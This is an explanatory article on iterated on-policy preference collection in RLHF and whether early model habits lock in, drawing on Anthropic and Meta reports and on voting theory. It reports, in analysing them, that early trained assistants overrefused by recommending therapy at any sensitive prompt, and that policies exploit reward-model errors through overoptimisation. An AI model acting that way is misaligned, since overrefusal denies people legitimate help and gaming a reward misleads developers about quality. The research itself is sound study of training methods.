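# Iterated on-policy preference collection and whether it locks in early model behaviour

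## How the method works and what locking in would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's choices between its responses. A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, generates two or more responses to the same prompt, asks a person which is better, and trains the model to produce more responses like the ones people pick. Developers ask for choices because raters find it much easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to give one an absolute score, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a practical guide to the method.

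Many developers repeat this process. The retrained model generates the next batch of responses, people compare them, and the developer trains the model again. Anthropic did this for early versions of Claude, and Meta did it for Llama 2. Raters can only choose among responses from the model being trained, so if it rarely gives a certain kind of answer, they may be unable to show the developer that they would have liked it. A habit of the first model could then last through all the later ones just because it was there at the start.

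Researchers call the model being trained the policy because mathematically it is a probability distribution π(y | x), the chance of response y given prompt x. The responses a rater sees for one prompt are the candidate set, and the rater's choice among them is a comparison. A round is one cycle of generating candidates, collecting comparisons and retraining. Sampling is on-policy when the candidates come from the current policy and not from older models, other models or people. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, says that practitioners use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. The difference matters here because a close relative of the current model may produce candidates that the current model would not.

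### One round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write the loop out as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each round begins with the policy from the previous round. The developer samples two responses from it for every prompt in a collection, a rater picks one, and the developer records the winner as y_w and the loser as y_l. As Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the other response, and both may be wrong.

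The developer then trains a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. (Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early account of the method, call it a preference model.) Something has to tie that number to people's choices, and the usual tie is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

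$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here Δ is the first response's lead in score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any lead into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have the same score, each wins half the time. A lead of one point means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

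$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores two points below.

These formulas use only the differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. So comparing two bulleted lists gives information about the gap between their scores, but not about the gap between either list and a paragraph of prose. The reward model will still score the paragraph, but only by extrapolating. The Bradley-Terry model also gives each response one score for all raters, so it cannot distinguish raters who split firmly 60 to 40 from raters who all waver and lean slightly one way.

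With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score highly without straying too far from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model from before RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL penalty (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy makes common what the reference policy makes rare. The weight β sets how much that costs. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The exact solution is

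$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response starts from its probability under the reference policy, and the reward scales that probability up or down. Take a reference policy that answers in bullet points 98 times out of 100 and in prose twice, and suppose that the reward model puts prose two points ahead, so that raters would choose prose 88% of the time. With β = 1 the best policy uses prose in 13% of its answers. With β = 0.5 the figure is 53%, and with β = 0.25 it is 98%. How hard the original habit is to shift depends a great deal on one setting.

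Actual training only approximates this solution. The common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, samples responses from the policy during training and raises the probability of those that score well, so a format that never appears in the samples gets no reward, however well it would have scored. The penalty can also be very weak. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 and thought it might be wholly unnecessary. At that weight, the penalty barely restrains the policy, which more likely stays near its starting point because training stops after a limited number of steps.

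Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They solve the last formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The reward-model loss then turns into a loss on the policy itself:

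$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This simplifies the method, but DPO still relies on comparisons and a reference policy, so the questions about menus and habits both remain. The original version learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while later iterative versions draw new candidates from the updated policy in each round.

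### Why developers wanted fresh comparisons

If a developer collects comparisons only once and keeps training against the same reward model, that reward model has learned only from the first model's responses, most of which deserved low scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason reward models diverge from human judgement at high scores, and the reason several developers adopted repeated rounds of collection. The policy's responses soon become very different from the old ones. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic's training curves, put the average ratio between a response's new probability and its old one at more than e^25, or about 70 billion.

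Out there the reward model is guessing, and training seeks out the guesses that err on the generous side. The result is overoptimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as a regime in which pushing the reward model's score up drives true quality down. Fresh comparisons are the remedy that Bai and colleagues proposed. The latest policy produces responses near the top of the range, raters compare those, and the next reward model learns to tell good from very good. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses behind it, so that each new round calls for learning it afresh. (A model that takes both responses at once and predicts the winner would not have this dependence, at least in the ideal case.)

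All of this requires only that the candidates include responses like the current policy's, not that they all come from it. Bai and colleagues give an example of what may go wrong when a preference model is trained only on model-written responses. They gave their preference models two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent but subtly false. The preference models strongly favoured the false one. People had written both answers, and the researchers suspected that the preference models made this mistake because they had been trained only on text generated by language models. On-policy comparisons may therefore make a reward model reliable on the responses the policy already gives, but leave it unreliable on others the policy might give instead.

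How much fresh human data developers now use is unclear. Lambert writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how developers of the latest models divide the work between human and AI raters. Lambert also calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented", although Dong and colleagues cite several experiments in which new comparisons worked better than fixed ones.

### How an early model can act on a later one

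An early model can influence its successors through the stored comparisons, the starting weights, and the reference policy. A developer can allow or block each of these influences separately.

Early behaviour can carry forward most plainly through stored comparisons. Wolf and colleagues list three things a developer may do with data from earlier rounds: discard it, pool all of it, or keep a sample from each round. Pooling lets the first model's responses influence every later reward model. Early behaviour can also carry forward through conversations. Raters often judge every reply in a long exchange, and the exchange customarily continues from the reply they chose, so the prompt for the next comparison contains text from a model. Bai and colleagues took prompts for training the policy from their comparison data, so a later model was trained to answer in conversations whose earlier turns came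 from its predecessors. A model with three bulleted replies above it may well add a fourth. But old comparisons can also work against a habit, because if the first model was more varied than its successors, its round may be the only one in which raters saw bullets and prose side by side.

The developer can start each round from the same initial model, as Wolf and colleagues report that Anthropic did, from the latest policy, or from a weighted average of older and newer weights. Starting from the latest policy saves computation, but Wolf and colleagues warn that later rounds may then fail to undo a bad behaviour that an earlier round instilled. This is close to what people mean by lock-in, but it is a possible risk of the design choice, not yet a finding.

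The reference policy can stay fixed or move. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, always measure the penalty from the initial model, and contrast this with a parallel project that resets the reference to the previous round's model. For the bulleted model from above, with β = 1, a two-point lead for prose and a fixed reference, the best policy uses prose 13% of the time, even after twenty rounds. If the reference moves, the same lead counts again in each round, and the share of prose goes from 13% to 53% to 89%. A moving reference therefore reduces the first model's influence, but it does so in favour of whatever the reward model prefers. If the reward model had wrongly favoured bullets, the little remaining prose would have disappeared just as quickly.

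New candidates come from the current policy, so they carry forward whatever the weights and the reference policy have preserved. Once raters have compared them, they join the store. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "self-reinforcing loop" because the current model affects both the next candidates and, where developers refresh it, the next reference policy.

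### Three claims that people run together

There are three main complaints about on-policy rounds. The first is that raters cannot express some of their preferences. The second is that the policy's outputs concentrate, meaning they lose variety. The third is that the outcome is path dependent, meaning different starting models or early rounds lead to lastingly different final models even with the same raters and methods. If an assistant answers nearly everything in bullet points, any one of these claims could be true of it while the other two were false.

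A preference is inexpressible when no comparison available to raters could reveal it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who must choose between an apple and a banana but wants a mamey (a tropical fruit). In its more serious example, a user writes about a loss and would like a reply that speaks to their faith, but the model offers only secular comfort. For the bulleted assistant, suppose that most raters would like a single plain sentence best, but no model the developer could start from ever answers in one, so raters never get to choose it. Raters prefer bullets to long prose, so every starting model ends up using bullets, though the answers may still differ in content, length and tone as much as before.

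Only a strong habit is likely to lock in, because lock-in depends on coverage, or how often the candidate sets contain a given kind of response. If an assistant uses bullets 98% of the time and prose otherwise, two independent draws will differ in format about 4% of the time. Raters can then choose prose over bullets in about 390 of ten thousand comparisons, which should be enough to show a general preference. At 99.9% bullets, only about 20 comparisons offer that choice, and they are spread across every topic users ask about.

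Testing the claim requires showing raters the missing answer. A person can write it, or the developer can use what Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that each response makes others of the same kind less likely. If raters often choose the one-sentence answer and ordinary candidate sets almost never contain it, that supports the claim. If raters pass it over, or ordinary sets already contained it often enough, that counts against the claim. The answer's rarity alone isn't sufficient evidence, because raters may not want it.

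Concentration is a fall in the variety of the policy's outputs, regardless of which outputs remain. For example, an assistant might start out with 60% bullets and 40% prose. Raters see both formats in about half of all candidate sets and choose bullets three times out of four. With β = 0.3, the best policy after a single round uses bullets 98% of the time. This reflects the preferences raters expressed, and if most of them prefer bullets, a policy that starts with mostly prose will also end up using mostly bullets after a few rounds with a moving reference. The quarter who voted for prose lose out because of how the method adds up votes, and more prose in the candidate sets would not help them. Researchers can test for concentration by giving the policy from each round the same prompts and measuring how varied the answers are. A steady fall in variety is evidence of concentration and a flat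 line is evidence against it, but neither shows whether raters got what they wanted.

Path dependence can occur without making anyone worse off. Suppose one developer starts from a model with 80% bullets, another starts from a model with 20%, and raters are indifferent between the formats. Raters see both formats together in a third of the candidate sets, so they could express a preference if they had one. Because they have none, the reward model scores the formats equally and the exact solution leaves the proportions unchanged. The two assistants remain permanently different, each as varied as it was at the start. Establishing path dependence requires at least two runs that differ only in the starting model or the early rounds. If the final models differ by more than repeated runs from one start do, that is evidence for path dependence, and if they converge, that is evidence against it.

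Lock-in is path dependence in which an early behaviour persists even though raters would have chosen an alternative had they been shown it. Suppose the bulleted answers in the first round happen to be more accurate. Raters pick them for their accuracy, but the reward model credits the bullets. Training then raises the share of bulleted answers from 90% to 99.9%, and candidate sets containing both formats drop from 18 in every 100 to 2 in every 1,000. This concentration removes nearly all the comparisons that would have exposed the mistake, so raters can almost never express a preference that they could have expressed a round earlier.

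Fresh rounds can also undo such mistakes. When the reward model overrates a behaviour but the policy still produces alternatives, raters compare the two in the next round and prefer the alternatives. Which process is faster is an open question, and the answer may depend on the behaviour.

The direct test for lock-in is to run the method from two different starts and show raters the final models' answers side by side. If raters clearly prefer one model's answers, the other run has got stuck with something they would not have chosen. If they split evenly, the difference is harmless. A habit that lasts through ten rounds of a single run is not enough to show lock-in, because raters may have liked it in every round, and a single run can't show where a different start would have led.

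## What developers have reported from repeated rounds

The fullest records of training in rounds come from Anthropic in 2022 and from Meta in 2023 and 2024. They describe full-scale training with paid raters and large models, including several problems the developers encountered. They can show whether the candidate responses grew more alike and which habits the developers noticed. They can't establish lock-in, because neither company reports a second run from a different starting point. Anthropic's one controlled experiment on its rounds compared two datasets of equal size, not two starting points.

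### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues describe three stages of preference collection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers first talked to a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the second stage, the same model generated several responses for each turn, most often 16, and the researchers used an early preference model to select the best ones to show crowdworkers. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. In the third stage, the researchers deployed models trained with reinforcement learning, updated them roughly once a week for about five weeks, and collected another 22,000 comparisons, all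 for helpfulness.

In these last weeks they pooled each new batch of comparisons with all the earlier ones, and trained new preference models and new policies on the whole collection. They called this "online" training, but noted that the term usually means continuing to train one model rather than training a new one each time. Every policy started from the original assistant, so a quirk that one week's policy picked up in training could reach the next week's policy through the comparisons but not through the weights. Each round also started with any habits the original assistant had.

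The original assistant also wrote the candidate responses for about 81% of the stored helpfulness comparisons and practically all of the harmlessness ones, including responses that a preference model had filtered. Although Anthropic's policy models changed weekly, the preference models learned most of what they knew about people's choices from the original assistant's responses.

Bai and colleagues worried that the online rounds would give crowdworkers less varied responses to choose from, because reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy. They partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in a training run and from different weeks. A crowdworker might see a response from the current week's policy next to one from an earlier policy.

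How much this helps depends on how far apart the snapshots are. When an assistant's share of bulleted answers has risen from 90% to 99.9%, two answers from the current policy almost never differ in format, but pairing one answer from each policy gives raters both formats in about 10% of pairs. An old snapshot is therefore an easy way to keep showing raters a disappearing behaviour. It helps much less with a behaviour that the original assistant hardly ever showed, since every snapshot was trained from that assistant. The researchers wrote only that deploying several models would "(perhaps)" improve the diversity of the data.

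The final preference model was trained on comparisons from all three stages. On held-out comparisons, it predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time for the original assistant's responses, 70% for the filtered ones and 67% for those from the online rounds, where guessing would score 50%. Bai and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that the responses had become better and therefore harder to tell apart, which made them optimistic about online training. Consistent with this, the same preference model gave the later responses higher scores. But accuracy could also have fallen because its training data included the fewest comparisons from the online rounds, or because a low-entropy policy can produce responses so similar that they are hard to rank.

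The crowdworkers' own choices are better evidence of progress. The workers clearly preferred the online models to earlier ones, although the size of the improvement did not match what the preference models had predicted. However, the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues thought that its quality had probably improved, and warned that this made the online rounds harder to judge. No second group of raters worked on an unchanged model, so some of the difference from week to week may come from changes in the crowdworkers.

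Anthropic once had crowdworkers compare its online model's responses with those of professional writers, hired to compose an assistant's side of conversations. The crowdworkers preferred the model's responses about 57% of the time and the writers' roughly 43%. The result favours the model, though the researchers advised readers to treat it with caution. Determining whether on-policy collection had missed a preference would require knowing what the winning human answers had in common and whether the policy ever wrote anything like them.

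### Why the harmlessness data had a gap

Earlier in the project, many of the policies Anthropic trained gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, they would recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to practise what they called "hostage negotiation", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it, but the preference model's training data contained almost no examples of this.

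Bai and colleagues traced the gap to the question they had asked crowdworkers rather than to on-policy sampling. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. With only two responses, choosing the worse one also identifies the better one, so a single comparison loses no information. But the conversation continued from the chosen response, so each later harmlessness turn started from a bad reply and the exchange got steadily worse. The researchers concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models learned what to avoid but never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

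A flat refusal was probably enough to score very well under these conditions. If raters regard refusing as the least harmful response, then refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Training pushed the policy's harmlessness scores to the top of the range found in the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. The researchers partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They did not think more data of the old kind would be enough, and they planned to collect new comparisons in which raters would choose the best response.

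Using candidate replies from a different model would not have removed the problem, because crowdworkers with the same instructions would still have steered each conversation towards the worst reply. On-policy rounds might have made it worse, since raters can't choose a reply that negotiates if the policy always recommends therapy. Anthropic collected no harmlessness comparisons in its online rounds, so we can't tell from its data. Anyone who suspects that lock-in has made a model refuse too much should first check what the developer asked its raters to choose.

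### Llama 2 and the pairs that raters could not separate

Meta worked on a much larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons from raters in 14 weekly batches while it trained five successive versions of its chat model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). A rater wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with the last option also covering "unsure".

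Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, so little of the final pool came from the earliest models. The first three batches make up less than 4% of it and the last four make up 55%. Meta also mixed in comparisons from public datasets, including a large collection of human-written answers from Stack Exchange. It had used these datasets to get started and kept them because they did no visible harm and might stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. As a result, the habits of an early Llama 2 influenced the stored comparisons less than those of the original assistant did at Anthropic.

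Meta also tried to vary the candidates by sampling the two responses to each prompt from different variants of the model and at different temperatures. (At a higher temperature, the model produces low-probability words more often.) After each update, Meta used both the old and the new version to generate responses for the next batch, which let it check for regressions and could add variety.

Showing raters only two responses at a time, however, makes them less likely to see both formats together. Meta chose pairs mainly because they let it cover a wider range of prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, reports that OpenAI showed raters between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. For the assistant that uses bullets 98% of the time, going from pairs to sets of four would raise the share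 of sets with both formats from 4% to 8%, and sets of nine would raise it to 17%.

Despite Meta's precautions, raters found it increasingly hard to separate the two responses. Over the batches, the share of comparisons rated "negligibly better" rose dramatically and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues think this happened because the models had improved, so raters were often choosing between two equally good answers. Another possible explanation is that the two answers had become alike. Raters who see the same answer twice in slightly different words don't get the chance to express a preference that two distinct answers would give them, and the developer learns nothing from their ratings about other answers they might have liked more.

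Meta's other measurements give some support to both explanations. The answers with the lowest reward scores disappeared over successive versions, and without them, two randomly sampled answers will be closer in quality however varied they are. But Meta also asked raters to write harder prompts as the project went on, and scores on the later prompts were lower, so the later pairs may have been evenly matched without being especially good.

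Direct evidence also shows that variety fell on some prompts. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the wording overlapped. On factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same response even at high temperatures. They kept more of their variety on creative prompts, such as a request for a poem. Much of this concentration is harmless, since a question about a capital city has one right answer. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and the test measured variety within one version, while raters saw responses from two variants. Similarity between responses probably explains some of the negligible ratings on factual questions and fewer of them on creative ones. Testing this would require measuring how similar the paired responses were in each batch, but Meta has not published its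 comparisons.

Either way, the reward model learned very little from these ratings. Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 81% of the time when the rater called the winner significantly better, but only 55% when the rater called it negligibly better or was unsure. A batch could therefore double in size without containing twice as much useful information. Anthropic left out the comparisons where crowdworkers' preferences were weakest. This is a sensible way to clean a training set, but a developer who discards these ratings without counting them loses an early sign that the candidate responses have become too similar.

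### How Llama 2 got worse at rhyming

Meta trained the first four versions of Llama 2's policy through rejection sampling. The latest model generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and Meta fine-tuned on the selected responses. Up to the third version, these all came from the version immediately before. The models kept improving overall, but Touvron and colleagues noticed from reading outputs that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. They then included the best samples from all earlier versions and report that this solved the problem, but they give no figures for the decline or the recovery.

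This is the reverse of lock-in, because an early ability disappeared within a few rounds. Raters probably didn't want worse rhymes. Meta says it started from the base model for each new version, so the loss was probably passed on through the samples, not the weights. Suppose the second version rhymed a little less often than the first, and the reward model put little weight on rhyme. The winning poems would then contain fewer rhymes, and a third version that learned only from those poems would rhyme even less, even if no rater had voted against rhyme.

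Meta's remedy would preserve some bad behaviours as well as good ones, because the old winning samples carry forward whatever the reward model scored highly. If the reward model had wrongly favoured bullet points, fine-tuning on the old samples would have helped preserve them. Keeping old samples for fine-tuning also differs from keeping old comparisons, which affect the policy only through the reward model. Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of old comparisons in simulation.

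Habits could also pass between models of different sizes. Meta used rejection sampling only with its largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the responses selected this way. If every size of Llama 2 has the same mannerism, the smaller models may have got it from the largest rather than developing it independently.

### Wider choices and manual corrections in Llama 3

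By 2024 several companies were training in rounds. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert counted six rounds of preferences for Meta's Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, and found a similar procedure at Apple. He thought the reasons were probably mostly practical. Annotation companies deliver comparisons in instalments, and a series of small training runs lets a developer see early whether the project is on track. Developers may also have had little choice but to collect fresh comparisons. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face had tried and failed to train one model on comparisons collected for another, although only with a small dataset.

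For Llama 3, Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from two different models. After every round it deployed several models, which it could train on different data mixtures or by different methods. Some were specialists, such as one with extra training on code that Meta used to collect comparisons on programming. Two models with different training are more likely to disagree than two samples from one policy. They may still share a blind spot, since the specialists branched off from the same pre-training run as the main model.

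Raters could also improve the response they had chosen by editing it or telling the model what to change. Meta then ranked the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. This lets raters show a preference for something that neither response contained. Someone who dislikes a bulleted list can turn it into a sentence, and the reward model will learn that the sentence was better. But editing takes effort and starts from the model's draft, so raters will probably correct details more often than they write a different answer. Only some of the Llama 3 comparisons include an edited response. Anthropic's raters had also been able to edit responses, according to Chalkidis.

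Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, which contained responses from the best models of the previous rounds. For both, it kept only the pairs in which the rater had called the winner better or significantly better. Early responses therefore had little direct effect on the policy through DPO. They still affected it indirectly, because Meta used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the next model on those.

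Even so, Meta noticed in the early rounds that its data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks and that the tone was too apologetic. It wrote rules to remove or change the worst examples, and limited how often phrases such as "I'm sorry" could occur. Chalkidis notes that it is unclear whether Meta cleaned the comparisons this way or only the fine-tuning examples.

This is about the most direct evidence developers have reported on whether early habits persist, but it doesn't answer the question. Raters may have liked the emojis, or at least preferred the responses that contained them. They may also have disliked the emojis and been gradually removing them when Meta intervened. If Meta had kept training one copy of the model without intervening, later rounds would have shown which was true. The finished model is also limited as evidence, because a habit might be absent due to Meta's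 rules and not the raters' choices.

### What developers do now

Developers now appear to combine human comparisons with AI judges and automatic checks. Human comparisons were still central in 2024, although Nvidia had already replaced many of its own with synthetic data. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that they were the only part of the new standard procedure that still relied on people. He guessed, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent at least $10 million to $20 million on them for the final Llama 3.1 model.

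Developers have published much less since then. Chalkidis examined documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. He found detailed accounts of human feedback only for early models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5, the developers don't explain whether or how they use data from human raters. He suggests that companies may be protecting trade secrets, may have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, may have nothing new to report about human feedback, or may have replaced much of it with AI feedback.

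A lack of published reports is weak evidence that developers have stopped collecting human preferences. In its document for Claude 3, Anthropic lists choosing preferred outputs among its data workers' tasks and says that these choices help to train its models. Chalkidis found a similar statement in the May 2025 document for Claude 4, so Anthropic was probably still collecting human comparisons then. Anthropic has not disclosed how many it collected or whether the outputs being compared came from its latest model.

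Alibaba's Qwen 2 (2024) is an example of repeated rounds without human raters. Chalkidis recounts that the developers first used DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. The current model then wrote new responses, and a reward model paired the ones it scored highest and lowest for the next step of DPO. The candidates in this second stage are on-policy, but no rater sees them, which removes the main benefit of fresh comparisons. If the reward model scores bullet points too highly, it will favour them at every step, with no rater to correct it. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a research paper on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, builds its DPO pairs in the same way, using a model that scores each response against a rubric. The paper proposes a method and doesn't report any developer's practice.

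Cost is a strong reason to use AI judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, says that a human comparison costs $2 to $5, and that a language model can make one for a tenth of that and agrees with people 85% to 90% of the time. A developer could then afford to compare more candidates for each prompt, which would improve coverage. The handbook recommends four to eight responses per prompt, at several temperatures and from several models, because comparing similar responses reveals little. However, a judge that agrees with people about typical pairs may be much less reliable on the kinds of answers that models rarely give, which are the ones that matter for lock-in.

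A rule for discarding data can also hide minority preferences, even when the candidates are varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three human raters per pair and discards pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agree. Two out of three is 67%, so the rule, taken literally, discards every split vote. If 30% of raters prefer prose to bullets, all three will choose bullets in 34% of pairs and prose in 3%, so prose wins only 7% of the pairs that are left.

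For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers directly instead of asking people which they prefer. Meta found this useful for Llama 3. Training the largest model on its own code did not help and could make it worse, so Meta began running the programs and used the results to decide which solutions to keep. Chalkidis reports that developers now use rewards based on such checks extensively. These rewards don't depend on anyone's preferences, so a limited candidate set can't hide what people would prefer. But testing whether a program runs correctly doesn't train the model to change how it explains the program. Its tone and formatting still depend on where training started and on any preference data the developer adds.

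## Theory: what a limited set of comparisons can reveal

Developers' records rarely show whether raters rejected a kind of answer or never saw it. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming they know what raters want and then working out what a reward model would learn from a given set of comparisons. Most of the results below concern one round of training and one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses.

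### When the choice of candidates makes no difference

In the best case, the reward model learns the same scores no matter which responses the developer samples most often. This requires that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every response has some chance of being sampled, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

Each pair of responses adds a term to the reward model's loss, and that term is smallest when the predicted chance of winning equals the true chance. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a single set of scores makes every prediction correct, so sampling one pair more often only adds weight to a term already at its minimum. With unlimited data, the reward model would learn as much about prose from an assistant that uses bullet points 98% of the time as from one that uses them half the time.

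Raters don't need to compare every pair. If they rate a plain sentence one point above a bulleted list and the list two points above long prose, the sentence leads the prose by three points and would win 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this invariance fragile because it depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. The other two conditions are just as easy to violate.

### Rare answers

If a style makes up 2% of a policy's responses, only about 39 of 1,000 independently sampled pairs will contain both that style and the usual one. If it makes up 0.2%, only about 4 will. Even if raters prefer the rare style 60% of the time, it loses the majority of 39 comparisons in about 10% of cases. With 4 comparisons, it loses in 18% of cases and ties in 35%, so the majority reflects the raters' real preference less than half the time.

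Collecting more comparisons helps, but the number needed can grow quickly as responses become rarer. In the guarantees proved by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, it grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's share, because the data must also include comparisons between pairs of rare responses. If that share is 0.2% rather than 2%, the number is a hundred times as large. This many comparisons is enough for the guarantee, but a developer might manage with fewer.

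Developers can reduce the data they need by changing how they choose pairs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, analyse a design that draws one candidate from the current policy and the other uniformly from the remaining responses. With m possible responses, the data needed for their guarantee grows with m − 1, compared with m(m − 1)/2 when both candidates are drawn uniformly. For 100 responses, these factors are 99 and 4,950. Even a response that the policy has abandoned appears, on average, in at least one pair in 99. A developer can't list all of a language model's possible responses, but could imitate the design by taking the second candidate from an older model or a person.

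Comparisons cannot reveal what raters think of a response they never see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a version of the loss with a small penalty on large scores. Under this loss, a response that no rater had compared would score zero, the average of all the scores, because only the penalty would affect it. An actual reward model would instead extrapolate from the responses that were compared, but neither score would depend on what raters think of the missing response.

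### When raters disagree

Even with unlimited data on every response, the scores can depend on how often each pair is sampled if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Suppose a user asks for advice and the possible replies are a joke (A), a sensible paragraph (B) and a rambling one (C). The joke is the favourite of 55% of raters and the least favourite of the other 45%, so A beats both B and C 55% of the time. B beats C 95% of the time.

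No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these results. If A narrowly beats B and B nearly always beats C, then A should beat C about 96% of the time. The reward model has to compromise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, it ranks responses by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the same rule for any distribution of candidates, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. The reason is visible in the condition that the best-fitting scores r must satisfy:

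$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here μ_j is the share of response j among the samples, and P_ij is the chance that a rater picks i over j. The left side is response i's average win rate. The right side rises with its score, so a higher win rate means a higher score. But the win rate depends on μ, and therefore on what the developer happened to sample. For the three replies, counting a reply against itself as a tie, the average win rates are:

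| Shares of A, B and C in the samples | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.333 | B |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.5275 | 0.5225 | 0.275 | A |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.505 | 0.4775 | 0.4325 | A |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.5475 | 0.9025 | 0.475 | B |

B ranks first under uniform sampling, although A beats both B and C. B leads because it beats C by a wide margin, and it loses that lead when C becomes rare. If A and B are equally common, B leads only when C makes up more than a ninth of the samples. Narrowing the set of candidates can therefore correct a ranking as well as distort it, at least for a developer who wants the reply that wins every head-to-head vote.

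This effect requires at least three kinds of response. If bullets and prose are the only formats that matter, the reward model has one win rate to match, and a single gap in score can always match it. In that case, an assistant's tendency to use bullets could distort the reward model's scores only by leaving too few comparisons with prose.

Some of the reversals are tiny. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally common types of rater, raising one response's share from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. Their average win rates differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point before the change and by less afterwards, so the trained policy would hardly be affected unless the KL penalty were very weak.

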